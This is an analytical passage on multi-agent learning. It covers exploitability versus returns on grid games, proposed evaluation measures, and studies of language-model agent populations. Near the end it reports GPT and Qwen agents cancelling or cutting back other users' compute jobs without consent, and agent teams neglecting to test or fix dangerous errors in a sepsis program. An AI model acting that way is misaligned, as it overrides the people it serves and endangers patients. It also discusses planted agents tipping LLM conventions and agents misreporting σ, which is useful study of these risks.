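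Networked agents also take more steps. The trial and the single round of exchange add 101 steps to the 500 in each cycle, or about 20%. In the neural experiments they add 21 steps to 50, or 42%. The graphs show populations after the same number of learning cycles, so the comparison leaves out these extra steps. Plotting return against total steps would be fairer.

Selecting among updates also helps more when each agent has fewer samples, because the updates then vary more in quality. Benjamin chose settings at the low end of those he tested. For instance, he tried between 300 and 3,000 steps per cycle and used 500 on the small grid. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, updates based on 3,000 steps would vary about 2.4 times less than those based on 500, and the advantage of choosing the best would shrink accordingly.

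Benjamin defends these choices on practical grounds. Robots learning in the field cannot collect the enormous samples that the theory requires, so a method should work with rough estimates. He also gave the networked agents short trials and only one round of exchange, although more rounds might have helped them. He counts producing many updates in parallel as part of the method's benefit, because a population already contains 250 learners and central-agent training wastes the experience of all but one. These are good reasons to use networked training, but they do not show how much of its advantage comes from communication itself.

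Benjamin describes independent learning as an "implicit ablation" of communication, because it is the same algorithm with no rounds of exchange. That comparison removes alignment and selection together. Other controls would separate them:

| Control | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the σ values among the agents before they broadcast. | Alignment, communication and trial steps remain, but selection is gone. Any loss is due to selection. |
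| Let a central computer test all 250 updates and send out the best. | Selection and alignment remain without a network. |
| Train the central agent on samples from all 250 agents. | The central agent no longer has less data than the networked population. |
| Let each independent learner make several updates, test them and keep the best. | Selection remains without alignment. |
| Give the other populations 601 training steps per cycle. | All populations take the same number of steps. |

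One could also let only some agents broadcast, and make all the others adopt one of the broadcast policies even if their own σ is higher. With one broadcaster, a fully connected population would copy a single agent's policy, as in central-agent training. If σ were accurate and the quality of updates followed a normal distribution, the best of 10 updates would average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 250 would average 2.82. Ten broadcasters should then provide more than half the benefit of selecting among 250. If performance kept rising in proportion to the number of broadcasters, something other than selection would have to be responsible.

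The existing results contain a rough version of the first control. At a low temperature, a fully connected networked population agrees on one policy per cycle, just as a central-agent population does. The two differ mainly in how they select that policy. In the table-based games, Benjamin reports that central-agent populations generally performed as well as networked ones or better. Alignment alone may therefore explain most of the escape from the random state in those games, though the large variation between runs could hide a moderate effect of selection. The evidence that selection matters is stronger in the neural experiments, where networked agents often did better than the central-agent population.

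### When a false σ spreads a bad policy

Agents accept the σ values they receive without checking them. Suppose 249 agents wander in "cluster" and report their average return of 2.7, while one agent with a faulty sensor reports the maximum of 10. In a fully connected network at τ = 1, each agent has an 86% chance of adopting the faulty agent's policy. At the much lower temperatures that Benjamin uses for most of the run, nearly every agent adopts it. At τ = 100 the probability drops to 0.4%, but networked agents lose most of their advantage at that setting.

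An isolated false report does limited damage, because each agent updates the adopted policy in the next cycle and measures a new σ. If the fault persists, the population can copy the faulty agent every cycle. The risk also grows with the number of agents. If each has a 0.1% chance per cycle of reporting a false maximum, the chance that at least one of 250 does so is 22%. A central-agent population is exposed only to faults in one agent, but it cannot replace that agent's policy with a better one. An independent learner's fault mainly affects its own behaviour.

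Agents that pursue their own returns may also have a reason to lie. Benjamin argues that agents in coordination games benefit from communicating because they earn more when they behave alike. That gives them a reason to exchange policies, but not necessarily to report σ truthfully. In the "cluster" game, an agent gains if everyone joins it, so it benefits from exaggerating σ. The exaggeration is harmless if the agent's policy leads to a single meeting place, since all cells are equally good. In a game where agents do better by avoiding one another, an agent could gain by persuading the others to crowd together somewhere else.

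Agents could gain some protection by testing a policy themselves before adopting it, but this would require another trial. The test would expose a policy that does badly in the current population, but not one like defection in the prisoner's dilemma, which does well in a trial and fails only when everyone has adopted it. Benjamin lists malfunctioning and adversarial communication among the subjects for future work.

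## Does the failure appear with neural networks and in other tasks?

On a 100 × 100 grid with five actions, a Q-table has 50,000 entries, and an agent that takes 5,000 steps can fill at most a tenth of them. A neural network can apply what an agent learns in one cell to cells it has never visited. Benjamin and Abate repeated their comparison with such networks in a 2026 paper at the multi-agent conference AAMAS. Independent learners again hardly improved, and in one game central-agent populations did no better.

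Each of the 500 agents has its own network, which takes the agent's row and column and outputs five Q-values. The policy favours actions with higher Q-values. Its temperature is 0.03, so an action whose Q-value is 0.03 higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely. In each of 100 cycles, an agent discards its old data, takes 50 steps and makes 50 training updates using the data from those steps. Networked agents then test their policies for 20 steps and exchange them once.

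Benjamin ran every setting with ten random seeds and presents the results as curves of exploitability and return:

| Task and grid | Independent | Central-agent | Networked | Measured exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Target agreement", 50 × 50 and 100 × 100 | Hardly improve | Hardly improve | Improve | No significant difference |
| "Cluster", 50 × 50 | Hardly improve | Improve | Improve, mostly beyond central-agent | Perhaps lowest for central-agent |
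| "Cluster", 100 × 100 | Hardly improve | Improve slowly | Improve most | No significant difference |
| "Disperse", 100 × 100 | Do not improve | Below networked | Improve most | Lower for networked than independent |
| "Push object", 10 × 10 | Hardly improve | Hardly improve | Improve | Little information |
| "Evade shark", 10 × 10 | Below the others | About equal to networked | About equal to central-agent | Little information |

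In "target agreement", the central-agent population stagnates even though its agents always share one policy. A shared policy is therefore not enough to escape stagnation, and the failure is not limited to independent learners. The exploitability results for this game are also not robust. Benjamin and Abate wrote in an earlier version of the paper that networked agents generally had lower exploitability than the others on the 50 × 50 grid, but the 2026 version reports no significant difference.

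### Why one agent's experience is too little

The rules of "target agreement" suggest why the central agent learns so little. A crowd earns nothing there unless it stands on one of the four corner cells. If everyone wanders uniformly on the 100 × 100 grid, an agent spends about two of its 5,000 steps on a corner, and it has company there only 5% of the time. The central agent can therefore expect about 0.1 rewarded steps in the whole run. On the 50 × 50 grid it can expect about 1.4. On the 8 × 8 grid of the table-based experiments, it would get about 31 in a single cycle. (These figures again come from the rules, not from the experiments.)

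All 500 agents together can expect about 49 rewarded steps on the largest grid and about 720 on the 50 × 50 grid. Networked agents can make use of any of these steps, because an agent with any reward stands out while nearly all the others have an estimated return of zero. The temperature for adopting policies starts at 0.001, so early in the run that agent's policy can spread to almost every agent in range.

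In "cluster", an agent earns a reward for having company in any cell. A wandering central agent has company for about 240 of its 5,000 steps on the 100 × 100 grid and about 900 on the 50 × 50 grid. This fits the results, in which central-agent populations improved in "cluster" and did better on the smaller grid.

These figures assume that agents are equally likely to move in any direction. Freshly initialised networks may not produce this behaviour, because at a temperature of 0.03 even small random differences in their outputs make some directions more likely than others.

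### Emptier and larger grids

The neural experiments differed in much more than the learning method. The last column below gives the value of a crowd in one corner to an agent that starts from a random cell, as a share of its value to an agent already in that corner. Discounting during the walk lowers the value for the agent that starts from a random cell.

| Experiments | Grid | Agents per cell | Training steps per agent | Value of a distant crowd |
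|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based | 8 × 8 | 3.9 | at least 100,000 | 0.51 |
| Neural, larger grids | 50 × 50 | 0.2 | 5,000 | 0.04 |
| Neural, larger grids | 100 × 100 | 0.05 | 5,000 | 0.01 |
| "Evade shark" and "push object" | 10 × 10 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.42 |
| Cooperative tasks | 20 × 20 | 1.25 | 3,000 | 0.19 |

The incentives in "target agreement" depend on the density of agents. On the 8 × 8 grid, an agent gains a lot by settling on a corner even if no other agent does. At 0.05 agents per cell, other agents would rarely be there, so it gains little by settling first. Two agents that both stayed would each have a return of about 5, but an agent can no longer start that improvement alone.

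Distance affects exploitability even after a crowd has formed. Suppose half the agents in "cluster" have settled in one corner and the rest still wander. On the 8 × 8 grid, the average gain from deviating is about 1.9, after allowing for the walk. On the 100 × 100 grid, the settled agents have a return of 8.9, but a wanderer gains only about 0.09 on average by walking over to join them. Averaged over the population, the gain is about 0.04. Even a perfect measurement of exploitability on this grid would therefore barely distinguish this population from one in which everyone wanders, although the average return is about 4.5 in the first and about 0.06 in the second.

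Copying overcomes the problem of distance. An agent in the middle of the grid adopts a policy because it earned a lot for an agent near the corner, not because the walk to the corner is worthwhile from the middle. If the copied network also prefers the same directions elsewhere on the grid, the agent eventually reaches the corner.

### A task that needs no coordination

In "disperse", agents earn more in emptier cells, but only at steps when they choose to stand still. Every other action brings a penalty. An agent that moves at random chooses to stand still a fifth of the time, so its return is about 2 out of 10. If it always stood still, its return would be close to 10, because another agent would be in its cell at most 5% of the time. Any agent could gain about 8 by making this change alone, so moving at random is far from an equilibrium. Measured exploitability did differ between the populations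 in this task, and was significantly lower for networked agents than for independent ones.

Luck may have widened that gap. The return of a randomly moving agent has a standard deviation of about 0.9 in this game. The neural procedure uses the best of ten such returns, which would exceed the average by about 1.4 even if the deviator had learnt nothing. The returns of agents that always stand still hardly vary.

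The independent learners' returns did not improve at all, which is more surprising than their exploitability because standing still is rewarded immediately in every cell, almost regardless of what other agents do. The difficulty of forming a crowd cannot explain this, so the cause must lie in the learning procedure. One possible cause is that the learners discard old data. An agent that has begun to stand still soon has no record of the reward for moving, and its network may then drift back towards overestimating that reward.

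This makes all the neural experiments harder to interpret. Even a good independent learner might stay in the random state in "cluster", because no agent can gain alone, but it should leave that state quickly in "disperse". If these agents cannot learn to stand still, their stagnation in "cluster" is weak evidence that they fail because of coordination. Much of the networked agents' progress may also come from copying policies that happened to do well, and little of it from the training updates.

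### The shark and the object

Two further tasks use the 10 × 10 grid, where there are five agents per cell, so isolation is not a problem. In "evade shark", a shark steps towards the most crowded cell, except for an occasional random move. Agents earn rewards for being far from the shark and for being close together, so they do best by moving as a group. In "push object", an object tends to move away from the side with the most agents. Agents earn rewards for being near the object and for getting it near an edge of the grid, so they need to push from the same side.

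Good play in these tasks depends on where the other agents are, so the policies take an estimate of the population's distribution as an additional input. Networked agents count those within view and exchange their counts with neighbours. Independent agents have no such information, but this probably doesn't explain why they did worse, because the results hardly changed when Benjamin supplied the true distribution instead.

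The reward formula in his thesis implies that a best-responding agent can significantly increase its return in "push object", although he writes that it cannot, because the outcome depends on which way the others push. Before rescaling, up to 17 of the 21 available points come from being close to the object, and only four from the object's distance from the edge. If the object is in a random cell and hardly moves, a wandering agent has a return of about 6.8 out of 10. The agent could raise its return by about 1.8 without help by walking to the object and staying beside it.

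Independent and central-agent populations hardly improved in "push object", even though an agent could have earned much of the reward alone. So the task resembles "disperse" more than "cluster", and low measured exploitability there would more likely mean that the deviator failed to find the gain than that the population had reached an equilibrium. An agent can also earn more alone in "evade shark" by keeping away from the shark, since distance makes up half of the maximum reward.

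### When agents share a goal

Giving selfish agents a common goal is an obvious way to try to get them out of a poor equilibrium. Benjamin and Abate tried this in their 2025 study of mean-field control. They measured success by the population's average return and did not need to measure exploitability. Their experiments used 500 agents on a 20 × 20 grid, with five seeds.

In two of the six tasks, "cluster" and "target agreement", agents did better by gathering. In the other four, they did better by spreading out over the whole grid, over the four corners, around a ring, or over quiet cells close to a bar in the centre, and they had to stand still to earn their reward. Independent learners hardly improved in any of the six tasks. Central-agent populations did well in the two gathering tasks, where they beat networked populations with short broadcast ranges. They hardly improved in the other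 four, and around the ring they did worse than independent learners.

In the standard setting, an independent learner cannot observe the average reward, so it uses its own reward instead. Benjamin therefore ran a version that gave every agent the true average, but this did not help the independent learners. The reason may be credit assignment. When one of 500 agents stands still, its own reward can rise by almost 1, but the average rises by only about 0.002. Giving agents the true population distribution did not help independent learners either.

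Networked agents, by contrast, still learnt well in most tasks when each communication link failed with a probability of 90%. Ten rounds of exchange brought little improvement over one. When he kept the adoption temperature at practically zero for the whole run, networked populations still beat both alternatives in every task except "cluster", but their returns were generally lower and more variable than with a rising temperature. This supports his case for weakening selection later in training.

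### Where independent learning works

These results seem to conflict with independent learning's good record elsewhere. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common method that limits how far a policy can change in one update. In independent PPO, each agent estimates returns from its own observations. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested it on battles from the video game StarCraft, in which each agent controls one unit. With little tuning, it matched or outperformed leading methods that learn a joint value for the team. They suggest that it copes well with some of the changes other learners cause in the environment.

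Yu and colleagues later popularised MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic sees information about the whole game during training. MAPPO has not consistently beaten independent PPO in recent comparisons. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) tested both methods on eight simulated battles. Both did well in most of them, and independent PPO was ahead in three. MAPPO's shared critic estimated returns more accurately when enemies started out hidden from individual agents, but it offered little or no advantage when agents could see what they needed. When the trained teams fought one another, MAPPO had the best average record.

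Independent learners can also solve tasks that require agents to act together. In Level-Based Foraging, agents on a grid collect food, and some items need several agents to lift them at the same time. *Coordination Matters* (2026) reports that when two agents could see the whole grid, independent Q-learning earned a return of 0.994 and MAPPO 0.984. The independent learners failed in 19% of their attempts to lift food, compared with 53% for MAPPO. When three agents had a restricted view, however, MAPPO earned more than independent PPO. *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) also reports that, in a board-game setting, MAPPO learnt faster than independent learners and kept higher returns.

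Agents can sometimes succeed on a benchmark without sophisticated coordination. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained independent PPO and MAPPO on 37 scenarios whose designers had generally assumed that agents would need to remember past observations. Memory significantly improved returns in only 16. Independent learning may therefore have done well partly because some tasks only require agents to react to the current situation.

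### What could account for the difference

The most important difference is probably the incentives. In a StarCraft battle, a unit that starts firing at the enemy helps its team even if its teammates are still acting at random. Each agent can improve the result a little by itself, and the improvements add up. In "cluster", an agent surrounded by agents that are wandering can't improve the result by itself.

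Teams are also much smaller. Two foragers meet often, and each accounts for half of the other's experience, whereas in a population of 500, one agent's change of behaviour hardly affects anyone else. Implementations of independent PPO also often share one network among all agents, which aligns their behaviour much as central-agent training does, but Tessera and colleagues deliberately gave every agent its own network.

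Benchmarks usually provide frequent rewards, such as credit for damaging an enemy. When rewards are rare, agents can struggle to learn even with a shared critic. In a scenario that Lee and colleagues built to test exploration, agents suffered losses until they landed a precise hit. With a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, agents trained with MAPPO began to win a meaningful share of their battles only after 15 million steps, 3,000 times as many as an agent took on the 100 × 100 grid.

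Benchmark episodes also restart from a fixed or similar position, so agents repeatedly attempt the same opening, often close to their teammates. The grid populations never restart, so scattered agents must find one another again. Benjamin chose this setting because nobody can keep returning a large robot swarm to its starting positions.

### Conditions for the failure

Low exploitability and stagnant returns need not have the same cause, because a learning procedure can also miss improvements that an agent could make alone, as in "disperse". Several conditions make it more likely that the two occur together:

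| Condition that favours the failure | What experiments have varied |
|---|---|
| An agent gains little unless others change too | Exploitability clearly separated the populations in "disperse" but not in "cluster" or "target agreement". |
| The population is large, so each agent has little influence | The main experiments used 250 or 500 agents, with no comparison from two agents upwards in the same task. |
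| Agents are sparse, or good meeting places are far away | Benjamin varied grid size, which changes density and distance together. The discount factor was always 0.9. |
| Agents take few steps and make noisy updates | He tried somewhat longer cycles when choosing settings, but not runs of millions of steps. |
| Good policies cannot spread | He varied broadcast range, rounds of exchange, link failures and adoption temperature. |
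| The population never restarts | All his experiments used one continuous run. |

Giving independent learners information about the other agents did not fix the failure in these tasks, so lacking that information matters less here than one might expect. Yamaguchi varied density separately from grid size, but used one network for all agents and did not measure exploitability. Only Benjamin and Abate show directly that low exploitability occurs without better returns, and they do so on simple grids where agents have five actions.

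## What should be measured when a multi-agent system is judged?

Even an exact exploitability figure does not measure what would happen if many agents changed at once, which is the only way out of uniform wandering in "cluster". Other measures can supply some of this information. The figures for "cluster" again come from its rules, but here they are for exactly 250 agents on the 8 × 8 grid, so some differ slightly from the earlier mean-field figures.

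### Return against two reference points

The check that takes the least compute is to compare the trained population's average return with that of an untrained population that moves at random. It needs one extra run, without learning. In "cluster" this baseline is 2.7, and chance changes the average by only a few hundredths from one cycle to the next. If a tenth of the agents had settled in one cell, the average would be about 0.2 higher. That is easy to miss on a graph that runs from 0 to 10, but a direct comparison with the baseline would show it.

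The baseline has to come from a population of the same size. In one of Benjamin's tests, 200 agents joined a population of 50 partway through training, and the independent learners' return in "cluster" rose. He points out that it rose because there were more agents to meet, and that the learners had learnt nothing. Random wandering earns about 1.2 with 50 agents and 2.7 with 250.

Beating the baseline shows that training achieved something, but not how much more was possible. For that, an evaluator needs the gap to the best joint outcome. Benjamin and Abate call the return that agents get when all of them follow a policy its social welfare, and the policy that maximises it the social optimum. The gap is

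max over π′ of V(π′, μ^π′) − V(π, μ^π)

The formula for exploitability is the same as the formula for the gap, except that its first term contains μ^π, the distribution that the current policy produces. Exploitability measures how much one agent could gain by changing its policy while the population distribution stays fixed, whereas the gap measures the possible gain when the whole population adopts the new policy. For uniform wandering, exploitability is 0 and the gap is 7.3.

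The gap is also harder to calculate than exploitability. Finding the best policy is a single-agent problem when the distribution is fixed, but not when it changes with the policy. Most tasks, unlike "Cluster", have no obvious optimum. An evaluator can instead use the best return any method has reached, which gives a lower bound on the gap. Either way, the gap does not explain why the population falls short.

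The price of anarchy expresses a similar shortfall as a ratio. *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (Carmona, Graves and Tan, 2018) defines it as the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest cost that a central planner could achieve, and calculates it for a family of exactly solvable games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. For games with rewards instead of costs, the ratio is the best joint return divided by the return of the worst equilibrium. For "cluster" in the mean-field limit, it is 10/2.5, or 4.

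This ratio describes a game, not a trained population. If it is 1, every equilibrium is as good as the planner's solution, so zero exploitability guarantees the best return. If it is high, zero exploitability guarantees much less. Calculating it requires knowing the worst equilibrium, which is rarely possible in a complicated task. The ratio also doesn't show whether a good equilibrium exists. In "cluster", the best equilibrium matches the planner's solution, so a population that wanders has missed a better outcome that was available. In the large-population prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for everybody to defect. The price of stability, which uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst, distinguishes the two cases. It is 1 in "cluster" and unbounded in the prisoner's dilemma, because universal defection gives a return of 0.

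### Spread of returns and policy divergence

An average can hide large differences between agents. If half the population in "cluster" has settled in one cell while the rest wander, the settled agents have a return of 8.8 and the wanderers 1.8, so the standard deviation across agents is 3.5. Calculating it requires no extra data if the evaluator already records each agent's return, though the returns should be averaged over several cycles so that luck is not mistaken for inequality. Since the agents are interchangeable, a large spread also suggests that agents with low returns could do better by copying those with high returns, unless distance prevents it.

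A small spread in returns is much less informative, because agents that all behave the same way have the same expected return, whether they all wander or all stand in one cell.

Policy divergence has a similar weakness. Benjamin averages the distance between the first agent's policy and every other agent's, on a scale from 0 to 2. This requires access to the policies but no further simulation. It shows whether agents have become alike, but not whether they have learned anything useful, since 250 agents with the same uniformly random policy have a divergence of 0.

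High divergence can also be harmless. The measure depends on the cell where two policies differ most, even if no agent goes there any more. Once all the agents stand in one corner, what their policies would do elsewhere does not affect returns. Benjamin reports that returns and exploitability can converge while divergence does not shrink, particularly among independent learners. Weighting cells by how often agents visit them would remove this problem, but identical random policies would still score 0.

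### Deviation by groups

A more direct extension of exploitability is to let several agents deviate together. Suppose k agents meet in one cell of "cluster" and stay there while the other 250 − k keep wandering. An average of (250 − k)/64 wanderers share the cell with them. With k = 5, the cell holds 8.8 agents on average, compared with 4.9 in the cell of a typical wanderer. The reward per step is 0.39 in the larger crowd and 0.29 in the smaller one, so each of the five raises its return by about 1.1. With k = 25, each raises its return by 3.2.

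These figures treat the size of each crowd as fixed at its average. Crowds fluctuate, and because the reward is logarithmic, this lowers average rewards most where crowds are small. Allowing for it raises the gains to 1.2 and 3.4:

| Agents that meet | Return of each | Gain of each | Number of possible groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0 | 250 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 31,125 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 7.8 billion |
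| 10 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 25 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 2 × 10³⁴ |
| 250 | 10 | 7.3 | 1 |

The table does not account for travel. In a small group, the agents who arrived first would have to wait for the rest, so walking to the meeting point would remove at least a third of the gain if they met near the centre and about half or more if they met in a corner.

Uniform wandering is stable against any single agent but not against two that agree on a cell. In 1959, Robert Aumann defined a stronger kind of stability called a strong equilibrium, in which no group of any size can make all its members better off by changing their policies together while everyone else's stay the same. Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern later introduced k-resilience for problems in distributed computing. It considers only groups of up to k agents but is stricter about what they can gain, because no joint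 change may benefit even one member, whatever happens to the others. A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient. Uniform wandering is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient, while gathering in one cell meets both definitions for groups of any size because every agent already gets the maximum reward.

The two definitions differ when a population has split into two groups of 125 in opposite corners. An agent that crosses the grid alone earns nothing on the way and ends up worse off, but each agent in the other corner gains a companion. A pair with one agent from each corner can therefore make one member slightly better off, which violates 2-resilience. All the agents that cross would gain only if about 100 of the 125 walked together and kept one another company on the way. A smaller group would lose more during the walk than it gained by arriving.

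Searching for the best group deviation takes a lot of computation, partly because there are so many groups. If all agents follow the same policy, groups of the same size are interchangeable and the evaluator needs to test only one of each size. But independent learners all have different policies. Planning for even one group is also much harder than planning for a lone deviator, which involves only 64 cells. The rewards of two deviators depend on whether they meet, so planning for them involves 4,096 combinations of positions. With five deviators, there are more than a billion combinations and 3,125 joint moves in each.

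An evaluator can avoid most of this work by testing only simple plans. For each group size, there are only 64 plans of the form "everyone goes to cell s and stays there". Any gain found this way is a lower bound on what the group could achieve. This works in "cluster" because the useful plan is obvious. In a task where it is less obvious, an evaluator who tested the wrong plans would conclude that a poor state was stable.

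Some games have no strong equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, universal defection is not one because everyone would gain by switching to cooperation together, and universal cooperation is not one because a lone defector would gain. Agents that fail to reach a strong equilibrium have therefore not necessarily learnt badly. Measuring how much agents could gain by changing strategy, and how many would have to change together, is more useful than recording a pass or a fail.

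### Planting a group

An evaluator can impose a group deviation and let the other agents keep learning, instead of searching for the best deviation. If 25 agents in a wandering population are made to stand still in one cell, another agent that joins them gets a return of about 6.1 instead of 2.6, not counting the walk there. A single agent can now gain by moving, so independent learners have a difference in rewards to learn from. If the others join, and stay after the 25 agents start learning again, the population could have sustained the better outcome all along but lacked a way to start.

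A test in which nobody joins is harder to interpret. The new meeting place may be no better than the old one, or the group may be too small or too far away. The learners may also be too poor at learning to respond, like the neural independent learners that failed even to stand still in "disperse". If others do join, the evaluator still has to compare returns before and after, because a planted group can lead others to something worse.

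Researchers already run such tests on populations of language models that agree on a word. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) describes 200 runs for each size of planted group, and repeatedly halves the range of possible sizes to find the critical size to within one percentage point. Starting from the full range, this means testing about seven sizes, or about 1,400 runs, for each pair of words in each direction.

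The share of planted agents needed to switch a population from one word to another can depend heavily on the direction of the switch. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, calculated this threshold for every pair among eight words. In populations of one DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could move the rest from one word to another, but the reverse change required more than 63%. They also found that some switches needed a smaller planted group if they went through a third word. A population that resists one planted group may therefore not resist others, so an evaluator should try several alternatives before calling a state stable.

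### Four states of "cluster"

The next table applies the measures to four states. In the half-formed state, 125 agents have settled in one cell, and the other 125 keep wandering at random even when they pass through that cell. In the split state, the agents have settled in two groups of 125. Returns are out of 10, and gains do not account for travel.

| | Random | Half-formed | Split in two | Fully gathered |
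|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 10 |
| Improvement on random | 0 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| Gap to best joint outcome | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Average gain from deviating alone | 0 | 3.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Gain of each if the best-placed 25 agents move together | 3.4 | 7.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of returns | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy divergence | 0 | 0.8 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
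| Does a lone agent gain by joining 25 planted in an otherwise ordinary cell? | Yes | Yes, but the existing crowd is better | No | No |

The average return, the improvement on random and the gap all rank the four states correctly, but none explains the ranking. A return of 5.3 could come from a population in which half the agents have not yet found the crowd, or from one that has settled into about 13 equal groups. Agents in the first population can improve by moving alone, while those in the second have much less to gain unless many move.

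Exploitability is the same in the worst state and the best state. It is small in the split state because an agent that crosses to the other group only increases that group's size from 125 to 126. If the groups are in opposite corners, the walk between them cancels even this gain. The standard deviation separates the half-formed state from the other three but does not distinguish those three from one another. Policy divergence depends on what agents would do in cells they no longer visit, so in the two best states it can be anything from zero to almost its maximum.

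The group gain is largest in the half-formed state, where a wanderer could gain 6.9 by joining the crowd on its own and only 0.3 more by moving with 24 others. In the random state, the whole gain of 3.4 depends on the others moving too. Subtracting an agent's solo gain from its group gain therefore isolates the part that requires coordination.

Three of the measures are together enough to diagnose all four states: the return, what one agent can gain alone, and what a small group can gain. In the random state, the return is low, no agent can gain alone and a small group can gain a lot, so the agents have failed to coordinate. In the half-formed state, many agents can gain alone, so learning is unfinished. In the split state, the return is high and a small group can gain little, while in the gathered state there is nothing left to gain.

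### Why exploitability still matters

When agents pursue their own rewards, exploitability should still be measured, even though the average return ranks these states correctly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average return looks good if all agents cooperate. But exploitability is 1, because a lone defector gets 4 instead of 3, and agents that learn from their own rewards will drift towards defection until returns collapse. An evaluator who recorded only returns would have no warning of the decline.

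Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023), in *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa*, call a lone player's gain from leaving the planner's solution the "price of instability". This gain is the exploitability of the best joint outcome. They also analyse what happens when a larger share of the population leaves. In their model, those who leave do better than if everyone had followed the planner, which is a free-rider problem. One remedy is to change the players' costs so that selfish play produces the planner's outcome.

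In "cluster", the price of instability is zero because no agent wants to leave a full cell. A designer only needs to help the population reach the good outcome, not hold it there. In the prisoner's dilemma, getting everyone to cooperate once is not enough, because each agent then has a reason to defect. Exploitability distinguishes these two situations, but the return does not.

How much exploitability matters depends on who controls the agents and whether they keep learning. If one operator trains a swarm of robots and then freezes their policies, no robot will defect later, and the return deserves most of the weight. If the agents belong to different owners or continue to learn, a good but unstable outcome may not last.

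### Groups of language-model agents

No study described here tests the exploitability failure directly in language-model agents. A test would need to measure, in the same task, how much one agent could gain by changing its behaviour alone, how much a group could gain by changing together, and how good the joint outcome is. Existing studies usually measure one or two of these. It is much harder to tell whether the behaviour of a group of such agents is good than whether it has become steady.

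*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studied how populations of agents settle on a shared convention. In the main experiments, two of 24 agents meet at random and each names one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings, and its instructions do not mention a wider population. With three of the four models, the population agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds. Once a population had agreed on a letter, it kept using it.

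This game also has an equivalent of uniform wandering, although Flint Ashery and colleagues do not discuss it. If everyone names letters at random, two agents match one time in ten, so the average payoff is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35, whichever letter an agent chooses. No agent can gain by changing its choice alone, but everyone would get 100 if they all agreed. The populations start near this state and leave it quickly, because agents see what their partners chose. In a version with two letters, agents based on Llama 3.1 repeated their letter after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches. A learner in the grid games sees only its own reward, so it cannot copy a partner's choice.

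The result suggests that agents that can observe and imitate one another need not remain in a random equilibrium. It does not show whether a population can get stuck in a worse convention, because every letter gives the same reward.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always named the same alternative letter. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letters. The 2% was a single agent in a population of 48. Such an agent loses 50 points at every mismatch, so naming the new letter is not a profitable deviation. A convention can therefore have zero exploitability and still be overturned by one agent that keeps naming another letter.

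Critics have argued that the models recognise a well-known game from their training data. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the models, when asked, took it for a two-player game. The best strategy for two players would suggest sticking to the first successful letter, which would have made agreement across the population harder. This is a good reply to the charge that the models follow a script for whole populations. But the models may still have learnt from their training data to repeat what works, and it is uncertain whether they would coordinate as easily in a less familiar task.

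To judge usefulness, researchers need to know what a good outcome would be. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built 77 scenarios in which people's requests compete for a shared resource. They compared teams, in which each agent serves one person, with a single coordinator that serves everyone. In one environment, four to 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. Because Paliskara and colleagues assigned a value to every job, they could calculate the best possible plan. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of that plan's value, or 7% if they could not exchange messages, while the coordinator achieved 64%.

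The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted also fell, from 66% to 10%, as the number of agents rose from four to 16. This looks like a population stuck in a poor state, but Paliskara and colleagues did not test whether an idle agent could have got more for its user by acting alone. If it could, exploitability would have been high and the problem would have been individual behaviour.

They also measured how evenly outcomes were spread, with an index that is 1 if all users do equally well. They had to leave out episodes in which every user got nothing, because the index is undefined for them. The total value was not a sufficient measure either, because GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent, and episodes in which this happened usually scored higher than others in the same scenario. Such tests take a lot of computation. One run of a Claude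 Opus 5 team through 74 of the scenarios processes about 3.4 billion tokens, and testing deviations would add to that.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent doing the whole job. In one task, a team of nine or a single agent wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program could not both catch 95% of cases and stay within the cost limit, so the agents had to choose a balance. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. On a task to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's team scored only 3 points lower than the single agent on safety. A good result on one task therefore did not predict the result on another.

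Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they found fewer dangerous errors, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in a statistical analysis, though the link was weaker for the news recommender. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the program.

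Appointing a safety lead, without the written specification, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points, although the improvement varied between models. One agent with a different role could therefore do much of what the team had failed to do. This matters for the comparison with "cluster", because changing one agent's behaviour in a wandering population achieves almost nothing. The two failures look alike because nobody takes the first useful step in either, but they need different remedies.

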